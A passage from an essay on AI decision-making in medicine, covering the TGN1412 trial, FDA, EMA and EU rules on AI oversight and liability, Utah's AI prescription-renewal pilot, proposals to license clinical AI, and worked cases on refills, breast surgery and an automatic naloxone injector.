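The monkeys had released low levels of cytokines. *TGN1412*, a later review, concludes that this should have prompted more caution and that the developer had done too few tests on human cells. Four months before the trial, a report by Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences had also warned that most such antibodies have little effect in the animals used for safety tests. Several of the regulator's staff had contributed to the report.

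An AI system estimating the risk from the monkey studies would probably have made the same mistake as the experts, because the crucial fact was missing from everyone's data. A modern language model might have found the Academy's report and flagged how little time the protocol left between infusions. It could have done that as an adviser, and final authority would have mattered only if the reviewers had ignored its objection.

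Judging human reviewers by this trial alone is also unfair. They approved a trial that ended in disaster, so an AI system with the power to refuse it could only have helped or made no difference. The comparison leaves out dangerous trials that reviewers stopped, which rarely make the news, and an AI system might have approved some of those. A fair test would give past protocols to both reviewers and AI systems without revealing the outcomes, and count the mistakes each made.

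The simplest remedy, which needed no AI, was to wait several hours after the first infusion. The investigators would have seen the first man's symptoms by mid-morning, and probably only one volunteer would have become severely ill instead of six. Duff's group recommended giving such drugs to one person first and waiting long enough for a reaction to appear (CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The Royal Statistical Society also wanted protocols to justify the interval, and recommended that any trial with a foreseen risk of a cytokine storm take place in a hospital with full facilities.

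The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a guideline on first trials in humans in 2007, but the guideline did not remove the risk to volunteers. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts that the EMA revised it after a volunteer died in a drug trial in Rennes, France, in 2016.

### Current rules on AI

In January 2025 the FDA issued a draft of its main guidance on AI evidence, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it does not govern a company's choice of a target such as TNIK. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a seven-step process in which a company shows that a model is credible for one stated purpose, and the evidence needed depends on the risk. In one of the draft's examples, a model decides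 which trial participants need to stay in hospital after a dose. The FDA rates this as high risk because the model alone determines the monitoring, and a mistake could leave a participant at home during a life-threatening reaction.

The government's guidance register still listed the FDA document as a draft in July 2026. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

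The FDA and the EMA published ten joint principles in January 2026. The first is that AI should be "human-centric by design", and others are that it should have a clear purpose, good documentation and checks in proportion to risk (FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*). Companies do not have to follow these principles, and "human-centric" does not specify who makes the final decision.

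The FDA has been much more specific about manufacturing. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a company that had used AI to write drug specifications and production records. In the letter, the FDA said that an authorized person in the company's quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained how much review is enough. A quality manager could therefore approve an output after barely reading it and still appear to comply.

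Regulators use AI themselves. In 2025 the FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa, which can summarize reports of side effects and compare drug labels. CNN later reported that employees had complained that Elsa invented studies. The FDA's drug centre has a council that oversees both its own use of AI and its AI policy for companies. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* predicts that language models will spread to non-technical staff. A reviewer officially makes the decision to approve a drug, but if she relies on an AI summary that leaves out a death, she may approve a drug she would otherwise have rejected.

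Ethics committees could use similar tools. In 2025 Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed language models built for research ethics review, which would screen applications and check a committee's decisions for consistency, while people made the final decision. Such a tool might have noticed the missing interval in the TGN1412 protocol. But if the regulator and the committee used the same model, they could both miss the same problem, much as they did in 2006.

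The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, does not mention AI even in its 2024 revision, but it assigns several duties to people. A qualified physician or other researcher must supervise the research, and an independent ethics committee with at least one member of the general public must approve it beforehand. Researchers remain responsible for protecting participants, even those who have consented. The declaration does not forbid an algorithm from choosing a dose, but the researchers would still be responsible for the result.

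### Speed and the people who bear the risk

Many people who now have IPF will die before they could receive rentosertib. Ren and colleagues give a median survival of two to three years without treatment, and the drug is at least three years from approval even if it works. If AI could safely shorten the process, the delay caused by human decisions would lead to avoidable deaths.

How much time an AI decision-maker could save depends on which steps take the time. For TGN1412, 53 days passed between the application to the regulator and the ethics committee's final approval, so instant approval by an AI system would have saved less than two months. In the phase 3 trial of rentosertib, each patient has to take the drug or placebo for 52 weeks, and faster decisions would not speed up the lung decline that the trial measures. Regulators also need months to review the results of a completed programme,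 but software could help them read the files without having the power to approve the drug.

Larger savings would require shorter or smaller trials, so patients would receive drugs on weaker evidence. For rentosertib, that could mean relying on a 12-week result that might reflect chance. A dying patient may reasonably accept that uncertainty, and some countries let patients try experimental drugs outside trials. But a regulator can give patients this choice without letting an AI system decide in its place.

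Participants in early trials are also in a different position from the woman with the infected foot. The case for autonomous clinical AI is that the patient herself will do better. A healthy volunteer has no disease to treat, so she takes the risk mainly for other people's benefit. She can validly agree to this, but a claim that the system produces the best results overall does not explain why the risk to her was acceptable. Someone who approved the trial should be able to explain that to her.

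People do not always explain their decisions well. After the TGN1412 trial, lawyers for the injured men called the regulator's report a "whitewash". Still, there were assessors' reports and committee letters to examine, and the Royal Statistical Society used freedom of information law to question the officials. This kind of scrutiny is easier when people decide whether a drug moves forward, though a log of an AI system's decisions could provide some of it.

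The strongest argument for delegation in early trials is that it could protect participants. If a volunteer's temperature or blood pressure crossed a set limit, software could block the next volunteer's infusion until a physician had examined both. With a long enough interval between infusions, that could have spared five of the six men in London. A false alarm would have delayed the trial by a few hours. Letting software halt a year-long trial would be riskier, because a mistaken halt could take a useful drug away from patients whose lungs were already failing.

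## Who should decide, who should consent and who should answer for harm

Software that can start or change a patient's treatment needs more trust than software that can only pause a drug trial, because investigators can restart the trial. Governments have begun to set limits on the first kind. Their rules deal mostly with who must be able to overrule it, and much less with who pays when it harms someone.

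### What the rules require now

The European Union's AI Act binds companies and hospitals directly. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include most AI that EU law treats as a medical device. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

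Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and the later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

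Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, read the Act as ruling out fully autonomous decision-support systems. Article 14 seems to require less than that. It requires that a person can intervene, with safeguards in proportion to the risk and to the system's autonomy. The only use for which it requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it is identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Legislators did not write the same rule for clinical decisions, so Article 14 may allow a clinical system to act without prior approval while a person monitors it and can intervene.

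Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already restricts significant decisions made by software alone, and it is stricter when those decisions use health data. Companies can usually rely on a contract with the person or on the person's explicit consent, but a contract is not enough for decisions that use health data. A hospital therefore needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the decision for reasons of substantial public interest.

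This leaves a gap for unconscious patients. Elsewhere the regulation lets hospitals use health data to save the life of someone who cannot consent, but Article 22 has no such exception. Read literally, it bars software from making a significant emergency decision by itself unless a specific law allows it.

Having a doctor sign off on an automated decision might not exempt a hospital from Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when a surgeon approves whatever the software recommends.

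The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. Federal law regulates clinical software mainly through its definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded from that definition some software that supports health professionals, provided they can review the basis of its recommendations themselves. The FDA expects clinicians to "apply their own judgment when making final decisions", according to guidance quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). That guidance explains how the agency interprets the statute and isn't legally binding.

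Software that acts without a clinician falls outside this exclusion, but it can still be legal. The FDA authorized the retinal screening system, which makes its diagnosis alone, after the company tested it in a trial.

State laws are also binding, and they differ. California requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision that denies, delays or reduces care as medically unnecessary, but insurers there may let software approve care. Illinois forbids AI from making independent decisions in psychotherapy. Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient they are using it. Utah has suspended rules so that software can prescribe.

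China's national rules for online care, issued in 2022, are among the strictest. They forbid AI from replacing a physician in a consultation and ban automatically generated prescriptions. They are less clear about whether software may draft a prescription that a physician then checks.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) only advises governments. It states that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", which allows exceptions such as automatic defibrillators. The American Medical Association's policies are also advisory, but a court may use professional standards as evidence of what a careful physician would have done.

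### Whether software may prescribe under US federal law

Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen challenged the legality of Utah's renewal pilot in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2026. They asked whether Doctronic's software is a medical device and whether anything other than a human may prescribe.

Federal law defines a device partly by its purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software that asks about side effects and decides whether a patient stays on a drug seems to fit that definition. *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, excerpted on the medical blog gutsandgrowth, concludes that the software "should probably be considered a device" and notes that the FDA has reportedly not reviewed it. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches the same conclusion from FDA guidance.

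Utah and Doctronic reply, according to Bressman, that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. That is true, but Utah's authority over who practises medicine there doesn't let it decide which products need FDA review. A surgeon needs a state licence to implant a pacemaker, for example, and the pacemaker still needs federal authorization.

Whether AI can legally prescribe drugs is a harder question. Under a 1951 federal law, a prescription drug counts as misbranded if a pharmacy dispenses it without a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law". Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the plain text means a licensed human physician. "Physician" is too narrow, since nurse practitioners also prescribe, but they are human too. The consumer group Public Citizen considers the question open and thinks Congress or the courts may have to answer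 it.

Utah never licensed the software, so the state would have a weak argument that the software is itself the practitioner. In the signed agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division only allowed the company to authorize renewals and promised not to enforce certain rules.

Utah has a better argument if the practitioner is the physician named on the prescription. States already let pharmacists supply naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, under a standing order from a doctor who never meets the patients. But a pharmacist applies that order to each patient, whereas software would do so in the later phases of Utah's pilot. The problem hardly arises in the first phase, because a physician approves each renewal.

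If Utah is wrong, pharmacies as well as Doctronic are at legal risk, because the offence is dispensing the drug. The FDA's decision not to intervene protects them only until the FDA reverses it.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI count as a prescriber if a state authorized it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Even under this bill, Doctronic's software would need federal review. When Bressman wrote in April 2026, the bill had not left committee.

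Gerke and her co-authors also have clinical objections. They accept that automated refill programmes have helped people keep taking their drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. But they think autonomous renewal is unsuitable for drugs that need frequent dose changes, and warn that renewals without an end date could replace the conversation in which a doctor suggests stopping a drug. Utah's agreement partly addresses this concern by limiting how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician. A more favourable article in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), calls the pilot a "measured step" and emphasizes the shortage of clinicians and the cost of seeing one.

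The legal dispute has little bearing on who ought to decide. Congress did not consider software that prescribes when it wrote the law in 1951, and a later Congress could allow it by changing a definition.

### A licence for software

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, 2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose replacing the device rules for autonomous systems with something closer to a medical licence. Wachter expects physicians with AI to give the best care and Emanuel expects AI alone to do so, but they agree on how to regulate autonomous systems.

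Bergman described the steps for licensing an AI system to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The system would first have to score at least the median of recent human candidates on the three exams for a US medical licence and any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians reviewed its cases. A new federal office would license it for particular tasks in a particular setting, and the licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed.

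His example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The licence might let the software take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. He argues that AI can help existing clinicians treat only so many more patients, and that a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians requires systems that handle some care alone.

Bressman also favours licensing but rejects the entrance test. He no longer considers a board-style exam a meaningful benchmark, because models can score well on one and still invent facts, flatter the user or give different answers to the same case. His objection is persuasive, and it makes the supervised period the more important part of the plan.

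The reformers also disagree about who should issue the licence. Bergman wants federal certification to bind the states. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills, would have states recognize autonomous AI as a new class of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is similar, but adds that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. If states issue the licences, a system could be licensed to prescribe in one state but not in a neighbouring one.

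A licence partly answers premise 3b, because it would give a regulator something to revoke. Revocation would protect future patients and cost the developer money, though the software would feel nothing. Unlike suspending a surgeon, revoking the licence of a system that 400 hospitals depended on would remove it from all of them on the same day, so each would need staff who could still do the work. Bergman wants hospitals to plan for retiring a system as well as for buying and testing it.

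### Overrides, preference profiles and a way to reach a person

*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting override conditions in advance, so that a high-risk or irreversible intervention automatically brings in a human. That person could be a clinician, the patient or a proxy. The system would record who it was, which would help a patient who later wants an explanation. The conditions would need an exception for emergencies.

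They would also give the system a profile of each patient's preferences, built from advance directives and questionnaires about values, and updated as circumstances change. They imagine a 67-year-old man with advanced pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment whatever his prognosis. His profile records this preference, but the system recommends palliative care because more chemotherapy would probably be toxic and add little time.

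The profile doesn't settle his case. A patient can refuse any treatment but usually can't require clinicians to give one they think would do more harm than good. Someone has to judge whether a treatment with a small chance of giving him extra weeks is worth offering. If software makes that judgement without disclosing it, the man may never learn that another oncologist would have offered the treatment.

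A guaranteed route to human review would help patients. In Utah, patients can ask for a physician at any point in a prescription renewal, and Article 22 of the GDPR gives a similar right to Europeans who have consented to an automated decision. Brown and Yamoah also call for such a route. They describe phone services in Ghana that ask people about their symptoms and advise them whether to seek care, with no clinician involved. Users must first be told that software produced the advice, because otherwise they have no reason to ask for a person.

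### Who pays when nobody was negligent

Most claims for medical injury require proof of negligence. When someone was negligent, it would be fair to divide liability according to what each party controlled. The developer would pay for defects and for limits it failed to disclose. The hospital would pay if it installed a system without testing it locally or gave staff too little time to check it. The clinician would pay for errors she had the time and information to catch. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that courts may otherwise treat the physician as a "liability sponge" who is held liable for everyone else's faults.

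*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) ties liability for an AI system to its licence. The supervising clinician and the institution are liable while the system has a restricted licence or performs riskier tasks, and liability moves to the developer as the system gains autonomy (Penn LDI reproduces the scheme as a table). This matches liability to control better than holding a physician liable for a case they never saw.

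Dividing liability among three parties can still leave the patient having to seek compensation from each of them. A legislature could require the hospital or company that provides the care to compensate her first, then let it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Utah's agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, and requires the company to cover any claims against the two state agencies that signed it. But it exempts the software from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Doctronic promises to log every decision for review but doesn't promise patients access to the log, so someone injured by a bad prescription renewal might have to go to court to find out what information the software had.

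Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The law firm commentary *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes this cover as contractual, but the company's agreement with the state does not list insurance as an obligation. The cover may therefore depend on the company's own choice or on a contract with its insurer.

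Malpractice insurance normally pays what the insured person or company legally owes. It makes a patient who wins a case more likely to be paid, but it doesn't give her a right to compensation. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Until they do, it will be unclear how much the policy protects patients.

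Suppose again that a system wrongly selects amputation for people with an unusual pattern of blood flow, and that nobody was negligent. Product liability might help the patients, because in principle a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. In the United States, though, courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and patients who challenge a design usually have to show that a safer one was feasible.

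Two American legal doctrines complicate injured patients' claims against manufacturers. Manufacturers can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the physician, who is supposed to pass the warning on, but this rule makes little sense if no physician is involved. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. Stricter federal review of autonomous AI could therefore make the software safer but leave the patients it still injures with fewer ways to get compensation.

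The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, counts software as a product and makes it easier to prove a defect in a complex system. But an injured patient must still show that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is difficult if it made fewer errors than surgeons. In most member states, the developer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific knowledge of the time.

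New Zealand compensates patients for treatment injuries regardless of fault. Its statute covers treatment given or directed by registered health professionals, so a patient treated by software alone might not be covered.

A fund for injuries from clinical AI could fill these gaps. The United States already uses a tax on each vaccine dose to compensate some injuries. If one renewal in 100,000 caused a serious injury and the average payment was $500,000, a levy of $5 per renewal would cover the payments. If one amputation decision in 100 was wrong and each victim received $1 million, the levy would be $10,000 per decision. (These figures are invented.) Basing each developer's levy on its own injury rate would also give it a reason to find the flaw.

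### Assigning the roles

The table below combines these rules and proposals with the arguments about consent, oversight and irreversible harm. It is not an established standard, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Feature of the decision | Who decides | What the patient agrees to | Who checks, and when | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake is easy to reverse | Software may decide within set limits | The treatment, the software and its limits, for a fixed period | Clinicians, on a sample of cases afterwards | The company or hospital that runs the software |
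| A mistake is hard to reverse | A clinician must approve | The particular act | A clinician with her own evidence, beforehand | The hospital first, which can recover from whoever was at fault |
| Patients with different values would choose differently | The patient or her surrogate, among suitable options | The option chosen | Someone who confirms that she understood and chose freely | The hospital, including for misleading information |
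| Waiting for a person is more dangerous than acting wrongly | Software, under a rule that clinicians set in advance | An earlier agreement, or the law's emergency exception | Clinicians, on the rule beforehand and on every use afterwards | The organization that adopted the rule, even without negligence |
| Little evidence shows how patients fare when software decides | A clinician, or software within a trial | Taking part in the trial, if there is one | A clinician on each case at first, with researchers following results | The trial's sponsor or the hospital |

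When the rows conflict, a patient's known refusal should override everything else, including urgency. Urgency comes next, because a check that arrives too late doesn't protect anyone. Otherwise, the more cautious row applies, so software decides alone only if mistakes are easy to reverse, most patients would want the same thing, and there is good evidence from real patients.

Three invented cases show how this works. A 58-year-old man wants another 90 days of amlodipine, which he has taken for high blood pressure for two years. A 49-year-old woman has a small breast cancer that doctors could treat either by removing the breast or by removing only the tumour and giving radiotherapy. In a rural clinic at night, a man is unconscious and barely breathing, probably because of an opioid. He is connected to a monitor that can inject naloxone, and the only nurse is with another patient.

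| | Blood-pressure refill | Breast surgery | Naloxone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | High for most mistakes | Low after mastectomy | High for a needless dose, none for a missed one |
| Dependence on values | Low | High | Low, unless he has refused it |
| Time available | Days | Usually weeks | Minutes |
| Outcome evidence | Strong for the drug, weak for software deciding alone | Strong for both operations | Strong for the drug, weak for software giving it |
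| Decision | A clinician now, software after a successful staged trial | The woman | The monitor, under the clinic's rule |
| Consent | To the software and to continuing the drug | To one operation | Emergency exception |
| Oversight | Every case at first, then samples | Surgeon beforehand | Nurse at once, physician afterwards |
| Liability | The company that runs the software | The hospital first | The clinic |

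### The blood-pressure refill

Amlodipine is well suited to renewal by software because patients don't need routine blood tests to stay on it. Lisinopril, another blood-pressure drug on Utah's list, can raise potassium to dangerous levels in someone whose kidneys are failing, and can seriously harm a fetus. Whether to renew it therefore depends on facts the patient may not know. The two drugs treat the same disease but differ in how reversible the harm from a mistaken renewal would be.

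A defender of AI authority would let software renew the man's prescription now, because a late renewal can leave him without treatment. She might go further and let it adjust his dose from home readings, as an insulin pump does. She could also object that the last row of the table is circular, since nobody can collect evidence about software deciding alone until someone lets it do so. The staged trial answers that objection, provided that software that does well at one stage is given more authority at the next.

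An opponent would always require a physician's approval. He could argue that a man who feels well may not notice that his blood pressure has risen, and he may fear that small permissions will lead to larger ones. Mello thinks most of the drugs on Utah's list are low-risk but also warns of this, and the state has since let Nolla Health's software write first prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician chosen by the medical licensing board will oversee the reviews in that pilot, which gives some independence to a check that the company would otherwise control.

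### Mastectomy or breast-conserving surgery

Good evidence about outcomes can make a choice depend more on values. *Twenty-Year Follow-up of a Randomized Trial* (Fisher et al., 2002) compared mastectomy with removal of the tumour, with or without radiotherapy, in 1,851 women and found no significant difference in survival. After the smaller operation, cancer returned in the treated breast in about 14% of women who had radiotherapy and 39% of those who did not.

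The decision then depends on what matters to the woman. Keeping the breast may matter a great deal to her, or she may prefer to lose it and worry less about a recurrence there. She may live four hours from the nearest radiotherapy unit. The smaller operation leaves mastectomy possible later, but a woman who wants only one operation may not value that option.

Most defenders of AI authority would agree that the patient decides, but they would differ from opponents about how freely she can hand the choice to the software. If she has answered detailed questions about her priorities and wants the software to choose, a defender would respect that, as people respect a patient who tells her surgeon to do what he thinks best. An opponent would want her to talk to a person first, because the loss is permanent and she may have answered hastily.

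They would disagree more sharply about who decides which operations are suitable. Tumours in several parts of the breast, or earlier radiotherapy to the chest, can rule out the smaller operation. Suitability is closer to a factual question, and a defender could reasonably want the most accurate judge, human or not. But if software wrongly rules out breast-conserving surgery, the woman will consent to a mastectomy without knowing she had an alternative. The table's row on hard-to-reverse mistakes therefore applies even to this step, and a surgeon should confirm that an operation is unsuitable before anyone tells her it is.

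### The emergency drug

The man in the clinic may suffer brain damage within minutes. If he has taken an opioid, naloxone can restore his breathing. If he hasn't, it will probably do him little harm. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the condition, H the harm of treating someone who does not, and p the probability that he has it. Treating him is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H).

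If naloxone's benefit is 100 units and its harm is 1, the monitor should inject it when the probability of an overdose exceeds about 1%. Even fairly crude software could meet that standard, which is why weak evidence is sufficient for this case in the table. For a clot-dissolving drug with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 20, the threshold would be 67%. That drug could kill an unconscious patient who has a bleed in the brain instead of a clot. The clinic's rule should cover naloxone but not the clot-dissolving drug, though both are emergency drugs for unconscious patients.

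*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this caution. It tested a system on the records of 546 emergency admissions. The system took about two seconds per case and diagnosed 86.5% correctly. In the half of cases where it was most confident, it was right 98.5% of the time, so a hospital could let such a system act only when it is confident and refer the rest to a person. But it correctly diagnosed only about three of the seven patients with one type of brain haemorrhage. Seven cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the system treated no patients in this test.

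In many countries, clinicians may treat an unconscious patient without consent if waiting would endanger the patient and nobody else can decide. This exception does not cover treatment the patient has already refused. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario court upheld damages against a doctor who gave blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness after a nurse found a card in her purse refusing it. The transfusion may have saved her life. A monitor that measures only breathing and oxygen cannot detect such a refusal, so staff need a way to enter one and switch off the injector the monitor controls.

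A machine's decision to intervene would be easier to justify if the patient had consented beforehand. *Closed-loop wearable naloxone injector system*, a 2021 paper by Justin Chan and colleagues, describes a wearable device that detects when a person stops breathing and injects naloxone. Someone who chooses to wear it has agreed, while awake, to let it decide, much as a patient accepts a defibrillator.

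An opponent of AI authority could accept the injector by arguing that the clinicians who wrote the rule made the real decision. A defender would reply that the machine still decides whether this man meets the rule tonight, and that the opponent has conceded that software may sometimes make a final decision about a person's body. The opponent can grant that and still refuse to let software decide on the clot-dissolving drug, while the defender would allow it as soon as a trial showed that patients did better. Both would want the nurse to come at once, because naloxone often wears off before the opioid does and the man may stop breathing again.
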